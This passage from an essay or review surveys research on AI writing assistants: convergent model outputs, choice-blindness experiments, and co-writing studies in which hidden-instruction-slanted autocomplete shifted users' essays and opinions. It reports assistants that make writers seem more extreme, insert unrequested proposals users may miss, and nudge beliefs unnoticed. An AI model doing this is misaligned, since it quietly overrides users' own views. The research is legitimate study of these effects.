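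Kim and colleagues tested something closer to expanding a seed idea. They gave each model a human writer's main argument, a short biography and the tone of the original, and had it write the essay. In debates where several people had made the same main argument, they counted how many supporting points were unique. Among the human writers, 41 percent of the points were unique, compared with 9 percent when the models had only the question. When a single model wrote on behalf of different people, the average across the five models was 18 percent. The models gave different people many of the same reasons even when given information about each person. Their reasons also tended to be more general than the human ones, which more often named a particular case or a specific remedy.

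The resident's plan has this problem too. Short leases, grants and a part-time officer could go into a plan for almost any town. The plan also reaches its proposals quickly. In the newspaper debates, a paragraph of support led straight to a proposal 29 percent of the time in the models' essays and 12 percent in the human ones.

Some of this convergence is harmless, because answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary no matter who writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still passed the similarity threshold that an earlier team had used as a sign of convergence. The earlier team had no human answers for comparison, but its pairs passed the threshold two or three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction. In studies that track online writing over time, changes in post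 length can also produce an apparent effect. Liu and Shu reproduced 81 percent of one such effect by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length.

The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues are less open to these objections because both include people answering the same questions without a model. Kim and colleagues' experiment may still exaggerate the gap between people and models. Newspaper editors who invite several people to a debate presumably want them to disagree, so ordinary users might overlap more than these writers did. Kim and colleagues also found that 65 percent of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with only 3 percent of the models', but they picked each model's most typical answer for this comparison, which makes the models look more uniform than they are.

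Asking for variety helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues told models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model still covered only about half of the main arguments people had made, and often missed the more unusual ones. Current training may reinforce this narrowness. Developers score a model's answers in training with *reward models*, which predict the replies people will prefer. In every debate tested, two reward models scored the language model's essay above a human essay with the same main argument.

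### A better expression or a different opinion?

Most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment approved a paragraph written by the model, though on average these paragraphs made them look more extreme than their own had. The model's wording may have expressed what they already meant better than they could, or they may have adopted a more extreme view because it was well put.

The first reading has some support. People often write less forcefully than they think, especially in a hurry and for strangers. The writers had just put their opinions into words, so they were well placed to compare the two versions, and many said the model's was closer to what they thought. The largest changes came where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, as we would expect if the model were better expressing opinions the writers already held.

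But if the model's version expressed the writers better, it should have given readers a more accurate picture of them. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were, and found that the model's text made readers less accurate. This is strong evidence against the first reading as a general account of how the writers came across. The model may still have sometimes found a better reason than the writer had. A reader's rating of a writer's confidence can't show whether the paragraph makes the argument the writer had been looking for.

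The second reading needs evidence that the writers' opinions changed, and this experiment has none. The writers rated their agreement only once, before they saw the model's paragraph. The persuasion follow-up shows that the model's paragraphs can persuade people, but those people were reading a stranger's opinion and had not just written down their own. The second reading is still plausible because other experiments, as Bhat and colleagues note, have found that writing with an assistant can change people's opinions.

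Both readings could also be wrong. Nearly half of the writers who preferred the model's version did not say that it reflected their opinion better. They may have liked a clear, well-informed paragraph and either accepted that it was a bit too strong or not noticed. In a further experiment, warning writers that the model tends to make people seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited its text or preferred it.

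A second rating a few days later would help separate these possibilities if the experiment also had a comparison group who wrote their own paragraphs and never saw the model's. Even then, the extra 4.5 points of extremity are an average, which could include both people who had found the right words for what they already thought and people who had changed their minds.

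## Whether people notice text that departs from what they meant

Writers who barely edit a model's paragraph may agree with all of it, or they may have missed the places where it departs from what they think. We can't tell which from how much they edit. Choice blindness experiments test more directly whether people notice, because the experimenters know what each person chose and then hand back something else.

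### A card trick with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that they were studying facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up two cards, each showing a face. A second card, hidden behind the visible one, shows the opposite face.
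2. The participant points to the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter lays the cards face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. That left 354 swaps shown to the other 118 participants, who immediately reported 46 of them, or 13 percent. Some participants had only two or five seconds to look at each pair, but even those who had unlimited time and saw clearly different faces reported no more than 27 percent of the swaps.

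The experimenters then interviewed everyone, beginning with "What did you think about the experiment?" and ending with a full explanation of the trick. Anyone who now said they had noticed something could look through the photographs and point out the swapped ones. Even with these later identifications and the doubtful ones included, people caught at most 26 percent of the swaps. The interviewers also asked people who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice the swaps in a hypothetical experiment like this one. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 percent thought they would.

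People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some of their reasons fitted only the face on the card they were holding, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. So people could remember something about their original choice and still not object to the swap.

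Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. The experiment tested people who had no reason to check, and someone reading a plan they have just asked for often has no reason to check either.

### Reversed opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers they just called prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

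The survey was on a clipboard, with some statements printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements that said the opposite. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be allowed to. The experimenters then asked people to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

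Sixty-nine percent of participants let at least one of the two reversals pass. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which followed a reversal. They agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants who objected almost always said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

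Researchers have since used this method during three election campaigns. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) asked people about 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenter watched them answer, secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side, and stuck it over the original. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*) repeated this on the streets of Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and ran an online version that more than 3,000 people completed. In the United States in 2016, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020, *Depolarizing American voters*) had people compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as courage and experience, then moved their answers towards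 the middle.

| Survey | Format | Altered answers that people corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral opinions, Sweden | Paper | 47%, including a few at the debriefing |
| Election policies, Sweden | Paper | 22% |
| Election policies, Argentina | Paper | 40% |
| Election policies, Argentina | Online | 45% |
| Candidates' traits, United States | Paper | 12% |
| Candidates' traits, United States | Online | 41% |

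The American participants corrected far more answers online than on paper. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people trust a paper form to show what they think because they have never seen one change its answers, whereas everyone has used a faulty website. But the online participants were also told to look over their answers, did not have to defend each one aloud, and took part closer to the election. Any of these could explain the difference.

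People were more likely to catch a change to their answer when they felt strongly about that particular question. In the moral survey, they corrected more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, though they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Argentine participants online caught about a quarter of the changes to answers they had held weakly, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their most strongly held answers. They also caught more changes on issues central to their politics, which were social programmes and the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition supporters. People who thought of themselves as having strong convictions in general did no better in either Swedish survey. How strongly the resident feels about unlucky owners would therefore tell us more about whether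 they would catch the vacancy tax than their general confidence about town planning would.

### What happens to the opinion afterwards

In the Swedish election experiment, after people had explained several altered answers, the experimenters added up the whole sheet with them to show which coalition it favoured. For 92 percent of participants, the total contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. They then moved an average of 15.9 points towards the side the altered sheet favoured, on a 100-point scale of voting intention. A comparison group with unaltered answers moved 1.7 points.

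Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 percent of these voters were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure combines several groups. Only 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other, while 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided and 6 percent went from being undecided to having a preference. The remaining 12 percent were undecided both before and after, so the experiment had not visibly changed their position. The change in the average is better evidence of an effect than the 48 percent.

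In Argentina the effect disappeared. None of the 56 people in the street experiment who had backed a candidate changed their vote. Online, 5 percent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the street experimenters asked why they were sticking with their candidate, people mostly mentioned a strong dislike of the other party or said the questions had left out what mattered to them. The American participants' overall ratings of the candidates did not change either, although 94 percent of those who filled in the paper survey had just justified a summary score that usually described them as "open-minded".

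Opinions on single issues may be easier to shift than loyalties to a party. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. People who accepted altered answers on political issues as their own moved their views in the same direction, and the shift was still there a week later. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) identifies the reasons people make up for the altered answer as an important part of the process. Only the participants argue for the new position in these experiments, so they may be persuading themselves.

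If that is right, the resident would be more likely to start supporting the tax after defending it to a neighbour than after just approving the plan. They could also start supporting the tax without changing their general opinion of the council.

### Swapped text written by AI

The altered statements in these surveys were single sentences about the participants' own opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used whole replies written by a language model. AI companies often pay people to compare two replies and pick the better one, and use the choices to train models. Wu gave 50 online workers 20 such comparisons each. After four of the 20, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. They could not go back to compare the two.

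People reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 percent unreported. Wu had language models sort the written explanations by which reply they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation contained | Swaps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A report of the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Details from the reply they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for detail about what Columbus wanted, which only the chosen reply gave |
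| Details from the reply they had rejected | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", which only the rejected reply had |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the reply they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

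More than a third of the explanations described a reply that was no longer on the screen. Wu attributes this to implicit memory, in which the original choice still guided people who could not identify the swap. But they might just as well have remembered their choice and explained it without mentioning that the page was wrong. Some explanations could also have matched the original reply by chance. Classifying explanations the same way in comparisons without a swap would show how often that happens.

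These workers probably didn't care much about many of their choices. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were judging a stranger's conversation with a machine, and a worker paid to get through 20 comparisons has little reason to stop and complain. Wu also counted a swap as reported only if the worker explicitly mentioned it, so criticizing the reply on the page was not enough.

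In Saumure and Meyer's *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, participants wrote a message expressing an opinion, then saw a GPT-4 revision that was more positive or more negative than what they had written. The revisions substantially influenced what people ended up communicating. People accepted changes more readily when the revision was more positive, and those who had started with a negative opinion resisted less.

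This is close to what happens when somebody asks an assistant to improve an e-mail, and nobody told the participants that they had written the revision themselves. But people may notice that a message is more positive and accept it anyway. Someone who has written an angry complaint, for example, may be glad of a version that will cause less trouble. The preference for positive revisions still matters, because the models that Röttger and colleagues tested made writers sound more optimistic and less angry. Assistants seem to change text in the direction that people are least likely to object to.

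### The argument from swaps to elaborations

It is tempting to go straight from these experiments to AI assistants:

1. In choice blindness experiments, people often fail to report that what they received differs from what they chose.
2. If people fail to report a difference, they have not noticed it.
3. Added content that departs from what a user meant is like a swapped choice.
4. Therefore users often fail to notice when added content departs from what they meant.

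The first premise is secure. In every experiment above that swapped a choice or altered an answer, people let more than half of the changes pass. The other two premises are much weaker.

### From not reporting to not noticing

People may notice that they were given something they didn't choose and not say so, as when a diner eats the wrong soup because the waiter looks busy. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish this covert detection from real choice blindness, in which people don't notice the change.

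In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had been rated higher in a photography competition. After eight of the choices, the computer showed the rejected picture instead of the chosen one for five seconds, and the experimenter asked them to explain their choice. A camera recorded their pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed the swaps, gave people a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked them to mark the swapped ones.

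During the experiment, people reported 185 of the 328 swaps, or 56 percent. When Grassi and colleagues included the swaps that people identified on the sheet, the total rose to 92 percent. Guessing does not explain this, because people wrongly marked only about 3 percent of the pairs that had not been swapped. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, but on the sheet they identified an average of 6.7 of their eight.

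Most participants who reported only some of the swaps kept quiet at first because they blamed a wrong key press or a fault in the experiment. Of the ten who reported none, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", then gave reasons for choosing the picture. Others found the pictures so similar that they didn't mind which one they got.

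Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. This undermines what had looked like the most striking evidence for choice blindness. If people can knowingly invent such reasons, a fluent defence of a reversed opinion does not prove that the speaker missed the reversal. The same applies to Wu's 42 explanations that drew on the rejected reply.

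People who correctly identify a swap after being told about the swaps may not have noticed it at the time. They could look at a pair, remember explaining the picture on the left, see that they prefer the one on the right, and infer that there must have been a swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have affected the answers. But before participants were told about the swaps, the researchers asked them whether anything about the experiment was special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections. Those 30 had clearly noticed at least some of the swaps, though perhaps not all the ones they later marked.

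Pupil measurements support the same conclusion. People's pupils widened more when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw the one they had chosen, and by about the same amount whether or not they reported the swap. But a wider pupil shows surprise or effort, not that the person could have said what was wrong. An earlier team that saw pupils widen at unreported swaps took this as a sign of mental effort without awareness. Guesses based on pupil widening about whether a picture had been swapped were also right only 65.5 percent of the time, so the measure can't reliably identify individual swaps.

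The second experiment supports covert detection less strongly. In it, 23 people chose between grey photographs of women's faces, much like those in the original card trick. They reported 60 percent of the swaps at once, but later identified only 29 percent of the ones they had not reported, compared with 83 percent in the first experiment. They also marked more pairs wrongly. About a quarter of the swaps went unreported and unidentified. People's pupils widened at those swaps too, so some people may have been surprised by a swap and then forgotten it, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Others may have missed it.

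Grassi and colleagues conclude that there is "no failure of detection" in choice blindness. That goes too far, given the faces. They do show that silence is poor evidence of not noticing, and that how poor it is depends on the material. The relationship is simple:

share reported = share noticed × share of noticed swaps that people mention

In the photograph experiment, people noticed 92 percent of the swaps and mentioned 61 percent of those, so they reported roughly 56 percent. If people had mentioned the same share of what they noticed in the other two experiments, the 13 percent reported in the 2005 card trick would mean that they noticed about 21 percent of the swaps, and the 9 percent in Wu's experiment would mean about 15 percent. Most swaps would still have gone unnoticed on that assumption, but there is no good reason to expect the rate to carry over. Telling an experimenter across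 the table that he has handed you the wrong card is awkward, and an online worker has nobody to tell. If Wu's workers had noticed 92 percent of the swaps, they would have mentioned only about one in ten of those. That seems too few, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. Eleven of the 50 workers reported at least one swap, and another nine reported none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

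The Argentine experiment found a similar sign of awareness. When people left an altered answer uncorrected, they rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". But they measured detection by asking whether people wanted to change the answer, so the same result could come from people who felt that something was off and continued anyway. In either case, the lower confidence suggests that people can accept an answer without fully agreeing with it.

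People can also be wrong when they object. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected outcomes they wanted, with great confidence, when they had reached those outcomes through an incorrect action. A user who says "that isn't what I meant" is probably right more often than not, but the objection isn't proof of what they meant.

### From a swapped choice to an added detail

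Even if we knew how many swaps people really miss, we could not apply that figure to the plan for the empty shops. Most of the plan filled gaps in the resident's idea, so there was no mismatch for the resident to notice. The vacancy tax is the closest thing to a swap.

Even the tax differs from a swapped answer in ways that could make it easier or harder to catch. People in the moral survey had rated the original statement a few minutes before they saw it reversed, but the resident had never given an answer about the tax to compare with the plan. To notice the problem, the resident would have to read the proposal, think of owners who can't find tenants, and recall not wanting to punish them. Grassi and colleagues argue that people catch swaps when they clearly remember their choice, and someone with a vague idea may have very little to remember.

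The experimenters also drew attention to each change by having people read the reversed statement aloud or look at the wrong picture for five seconds, and then asking for an explanation. The vacancy tax, however, is the last of ten claims in a plan that mostly suits the resident, and nobody asks about it. The resident might miss it by skimming. That would not be choice blindness, but the tax would still be in the plan they took to the council.

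However, the experimenters lied about where the altered answers came from, while the resident knows that the assistant wrote the plan. A voter who sees a form apparently in their own handwriting has good evidence that they gave those answers, and can reasonably conclude that they meant them. The resident has no such evidence about the tax and can treat it as a suggestion. The higher correction rates in the American online survey fit this explanation, if Strandberg and colleagues are right that people readily suspect a computer error.

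How much this helps may depend on the kind of assistance. Nearly every sentence of an expanded plan is plainly the assistant's, but rewriting and autocomplete mix the assistant's words with the user's. The more closely they are mixed, the more the situation resembles the doctored survey.

The resident can also object easily. They can type "take out the tax" without embarrassing anyone, so the politeness that may have silenced people in the face experiment should matter less. Some of the other reasons for silence apply here too. Some participants thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and a resident might similarly assume that the assistant must have had a reason for proposing a tax. Other participants didn't mind which picture they got, just as a resident might not care whose art goes in the windows.

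Users also have more time than the participants in the experiments, who had a few seconds or minutes with each swap. The resident can read the plan again the next morning. Grassi and colleagues found that people became more likely to report swaps as the experiment went on, and Johansson and colleagues observed that anyone who catches one swap becomes suspicious and starts checking. A resident who spots one wrong assumption might recheck the other nine claims. But if the plan contains only one departure, the resident may have no reason to start checking.

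Some of these differences suggest that users would miss more of an assistant's changes, and others suggest they would miss fewer. So neither the 91 percent from Wu's experiment nor the 8 percent of swaps that went undetected in the photograph experiment is an estimate of how often users miss such changes. None of these experiments asked people to approve an expansion of their own vague idea. A more direct test would record a user's views, plant a claim that contradicts one of them, wait to see whether the user objects, and then ask about the claim.

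## How co-writing changes what people write about and believe

The resident who overlooks the vacancy tax still opposes vacancy taxes. Co-writing experiments test whether an assistant can also change what people believe. Researchers have people write about a public issue with an opinionated assistant, then ask for their views on the issue.

### Writing about social media

Much of this research builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an online experiment with 1,506 people in the United States. Participants saw a mock Reddit page asking whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote alone. Another 508 had an assistant that generated arguments that social media is good, and 491 had one that generated arguments for the opposite view.

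The assistant used GPT-3 to provide inline autocomplete, extending each suggestion until it was at least two sentences long. Writers could accept suggestions word by word or ask for different ones. To slant the suggestions, the software inserted a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. In early trials, the model's suggestions still shifted to the opposite view when a writer argued firmly for it, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

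Five hundred other people labelled the sentences in the posts by the view each expressed. Having an assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue the assistant's side. The average opinion in a post moved by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much posts normally differ from one another).

Opinions moved less. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects are small. If opinions followed a bell curve, a random user of the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a random person who wrote alone about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent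 if the assistant had no effect.

Readers who took the posts at face value would therefore overestimate how much the writers had changed their minds, although a single survey question is a cruder measure than a whole post.

Some of the change in the posts came from haste. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned further towards the assistant's side than posts by people who took four to six minutes. But the slower group had plenty of time to write five sentences, and their posts still shifted towards the assistant's side by about a third of a standard deviation. Most people also did more than accept suggestions. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant.

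The two assisted groups moved in opposite directions, and simply having an assistant can't explain both shifts. Comparing only one of them with the control group couldn't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having help, because the control group had no assistant.

A more serious gap in the design is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought before the study, and the assistant had affected those answers too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one. The resident might be misremembering in the same way if they said, after a session with an assistant, "I always favoured independents over chains".

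The figures on who noticed the slant are approximate because they depend on these recollections. Only 10 percent of writers said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it seemed to share their view, compared with 30 percent when it seemed to oppose it. About 20 percent of the writers it seemed to oppose thought it had influenced their argument, compared with 34 percent of those it seemed to agree with. Writers who reported an influence may have meant that the assistant gave them more material, not that it changed their minds.

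### Harder issues and a list to read

Social media was a convenient topic because few people have entrenched views about it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on more contested topics, with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

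In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

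On average, people who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The average doesn't show how many of them changed their opinions. Comparing the shift with the 0.2 standard deviations in the social media experiment would require knowing how widely opinions on testing varied.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before assigning each of them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. Writers who used it moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. This is better evidence of replacement than the social media experiment, because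 these people had stated a view before the assistant supplied another. Most of them probably kept some of their old view, since the average shift could reflect people moving from "definitely" to "probably".

In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion openly took a side, yet roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

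Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. But this selection probably makes the shift look smaller than it was, because people in the social media experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. A group that accepted none should therefore include more people who disagreed with it than the control group does. The group still leaned towards the assistant's view, which suggests that reading the suggestions while writing had some effect even on people who didn't copy them.

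People who read the list changed their views less than those who saw the suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from getting people to put the assistant's views into their own writing. The comparison shows that the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect, but a list also differs from autocomplete in other ways. People can skim a list and forget it, while suggestions appear repeatedly, fit the sentence they are writing and arrive when they are wondering what to say next. Any of these differences could make suggestions more persuasive, even to people who never accept them.

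The list is also the closest match in these experiments to the resident's situation, because the resident read a finished set of proposals. If the result carries over, the plan should change the resident's opinions less than the same proposals would if they appeared one at a time while the resident was drafting. That could change once the resident turns the plan into a letter or a speech.

### Reactive writing

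Bhat and colleagues studied what happens between a writer's pause and the finished sentence. Besides their 19 replay interviews, they analysed 1,291 logged writing sessions from the social media experiment described above, 462 of them by people who wrote without an assistant. Because the logs come from that experiment, they can help explain its result but don't independently confirm it.

The interviews suggested a three-stage process, which the researchers call *reactive writing*. In the first stage, *attention capture*, a writer stops to think and a suggestion appears before the thought is finished. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another noted that the assistant needed one second to produce what would have taken the writer much longer. A trained writer tried typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

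In the next stage, *agreement-governed inclusion*, the writer stops asking "What do I think about this?" and starts asking "Do I agree with this?" The second question is much easier to answer, and easier to answer yes to. One writer kept suggestions because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another, explaining that however negative they were, "they weren't wrong!" Most people can agree with far more statements than they would think of making, so a writer can apply this test honestly to every sentence and still finish with an essay they would never have written alone.

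People can also apply the test less strictly as they keep using the assistant. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, found them sensible, and then began pressing tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

The last stage is *post-hoc personalization*, in which the writer adapts the text they have accepted. Some changes are cosmetic, such as replacing "however" with "but", while others are more substantive. One participant deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media was good for society overall, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The same person then described their own experience, in their own words, to explain why they agreed with a sentence they had accepted, which meant they were supporting a claim that the assistant had chosen.

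The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One denied any influence, reasoning that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". This is a fair point about the rejected suggestions, but it doesn't cover topics the assistant never raised, which the writer had no chance to accept or refuse.

### What the logs add

Writers with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from its suggestions on average, but spent only about 7.5 percent less time on the task, roughly 249 seconds compared with 269 for writers without one. If the suggestions mainly saved typing, the difference should have been much larger.

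They had suggestions on the screen for about 110 seconds of that time. Based on how often people in the control group paused, Bhat and colleagues estimated that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. The difference of around 40 seconds is roughly the extra time people spent reading and judging suggestions. Without them, people would presumably have spent some of that time thinking of things to say, though it is hard to be sure.

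To see whether the suggestions affected what people wrote about, the researchers sorted the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and contact with friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text its users produced. Users wrote about half of the text on that topic themselves.

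Several measures point the same way:

| Measure | All text | Self-written text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in topic shares that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of mentioning a topic after at least one suggestion about it | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to whose idea the writer ends up with, because it leaves out everything the writer simply accepted. It seems to show the assistant's topics spreading into sentences the assistant did not write.

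However, what people write can also affect the suggestions they see. Someone already writing about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction, because the model is continuing their text. People who write longer posts will also see more suggestions and have room for more topics. Both would produce figures like these even if the suggestions didn't affect what people chose to write about.

Random assignment deals with this problem for the posts as a whole, because people didn't choose their assistant. Those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and connecting with people around the world. So the assistants changed the mix of topics. How much they changed the parts people wrote themselves is less certain, though the interviews make some effect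 likely. One participant said they "wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech'" without the suggestions.

### Why opinions might move

There are at least four explanations for the change in people's opinions after writing, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is a *demand effect*, in which nobody's opinion changed and people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues tried to limit this by not asking the main opinion question right after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later study included unrelated survey questions for the same reason. The list of arguments also provides evidence against a demand effect. A one-sided list should reveal the researchers' interest at least as clearly as autocomplete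 does, but people who read it shifted their answers less.

None of this rules out the possibility that participants were trying to be consistent. Somebody who has just written five sentences about the harms of social media may call it harmful in a survey a few minutes later because it would be odd to say anything else, even if they haven't guessed the purpose of the study or changed their mind.

A second explanation is that the assistant gave people new arguments, some of them good. If so, the effect is easy to understand, and perhaps there is nothing wrong with it. The list had a weaker effect even though it contained the arguments, which counts against this as a complete explanation, but people may have paid less attention to them there. Jakesch and colleagues also object that if arguments had persuaded people, the posts should have drifted towards the assistant's side sentence by sentence,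 whereas they leaned that way from the first sentence. I don't find this convincing. Accepting a suggestion changes the text immediately, whatever the writer believes, so we can't tell from the posts when opinions began to change.

The co-writing researchers seem to favour *self-persuasion* as the explanation. People who argue for a position tend to come to believe it, as the choice blindness experiments also suggested. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, Miller, Wozniak and colleagues used this to correct psychology students' mistaken beliefs. Students who wrote an essay supporting the scientific view changed their beliefs more than students who read one. This is much the same pattern as with the suggestions and the list.

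The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, which randomly assign experienced debaters to a side. Debaters became more confident in their assigned position and more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides, and also when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher. Debaters were therefore unlikely to be merely saying what fit their speeches, since that would have cost them money.

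It is less clear why arguing for something should make people believe it. One explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people feel uncomfortable when their words and beliefs conflict, and change the belief to relieve the discomfort. The discomfort should be greater when they chose to write the words, because they can't blame anyone else. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenters simply told some students to write, and reminded others that taking part was voluntary.

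The reminder made the second group feel much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their opinions. The two groups' opinions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. But students who wrote against their own view did end up more favourable to the policy than students who wrote about something neutral.

This matters for reactive writing because Bhat and colleagues suggest that the writers' sense of control made them easier to persuade. If the result for student essays also holds for co-writing, feeling free may explain why writers were comfortable with the suggestions but not why their opinions changed. Other explanations of self-persuasion do not depend on choice in the same way. For example, people who argue one side in writing have to search their memory for reasons that support it, and those reasons then come to mind more easily.

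Self-persuasion is harder to apply to the people who accepted none of the suggestions. They may still have argued the assistant's side in their own words, but two of the people interviewed wrote rebuttals. If writing persuades the writer, people like them should move away from the assistant's position. Analyzing the rebuttals separately from the other essays would be a simple way to check this.

The remaining explanation is a *changed set of topics*, meaning that co-writing changes which of their existing beliefs people think of when they give an opinion. Suppose a writer knows four good things and four bad things about social media and weighs them equally. With all eight in mind, the writer is neutral. After writing with the critical assistant, the writer thinks of all four bad things but only two of the good ones, and answers that social media is harmful on balance. The writer has not learned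 any new facts, been persuaded by their own arguments, or changed their beliefs about addiction or friendship.

This would explain why people can change their views without accepting any suggestions, and why few of them notice, since every consideration is their own. If so, much of the effect should fade once other considerations come back to mind. A plan full of measures aimed at owners could then make the problem look like the owners' fault, even if the resident rejected every measure.

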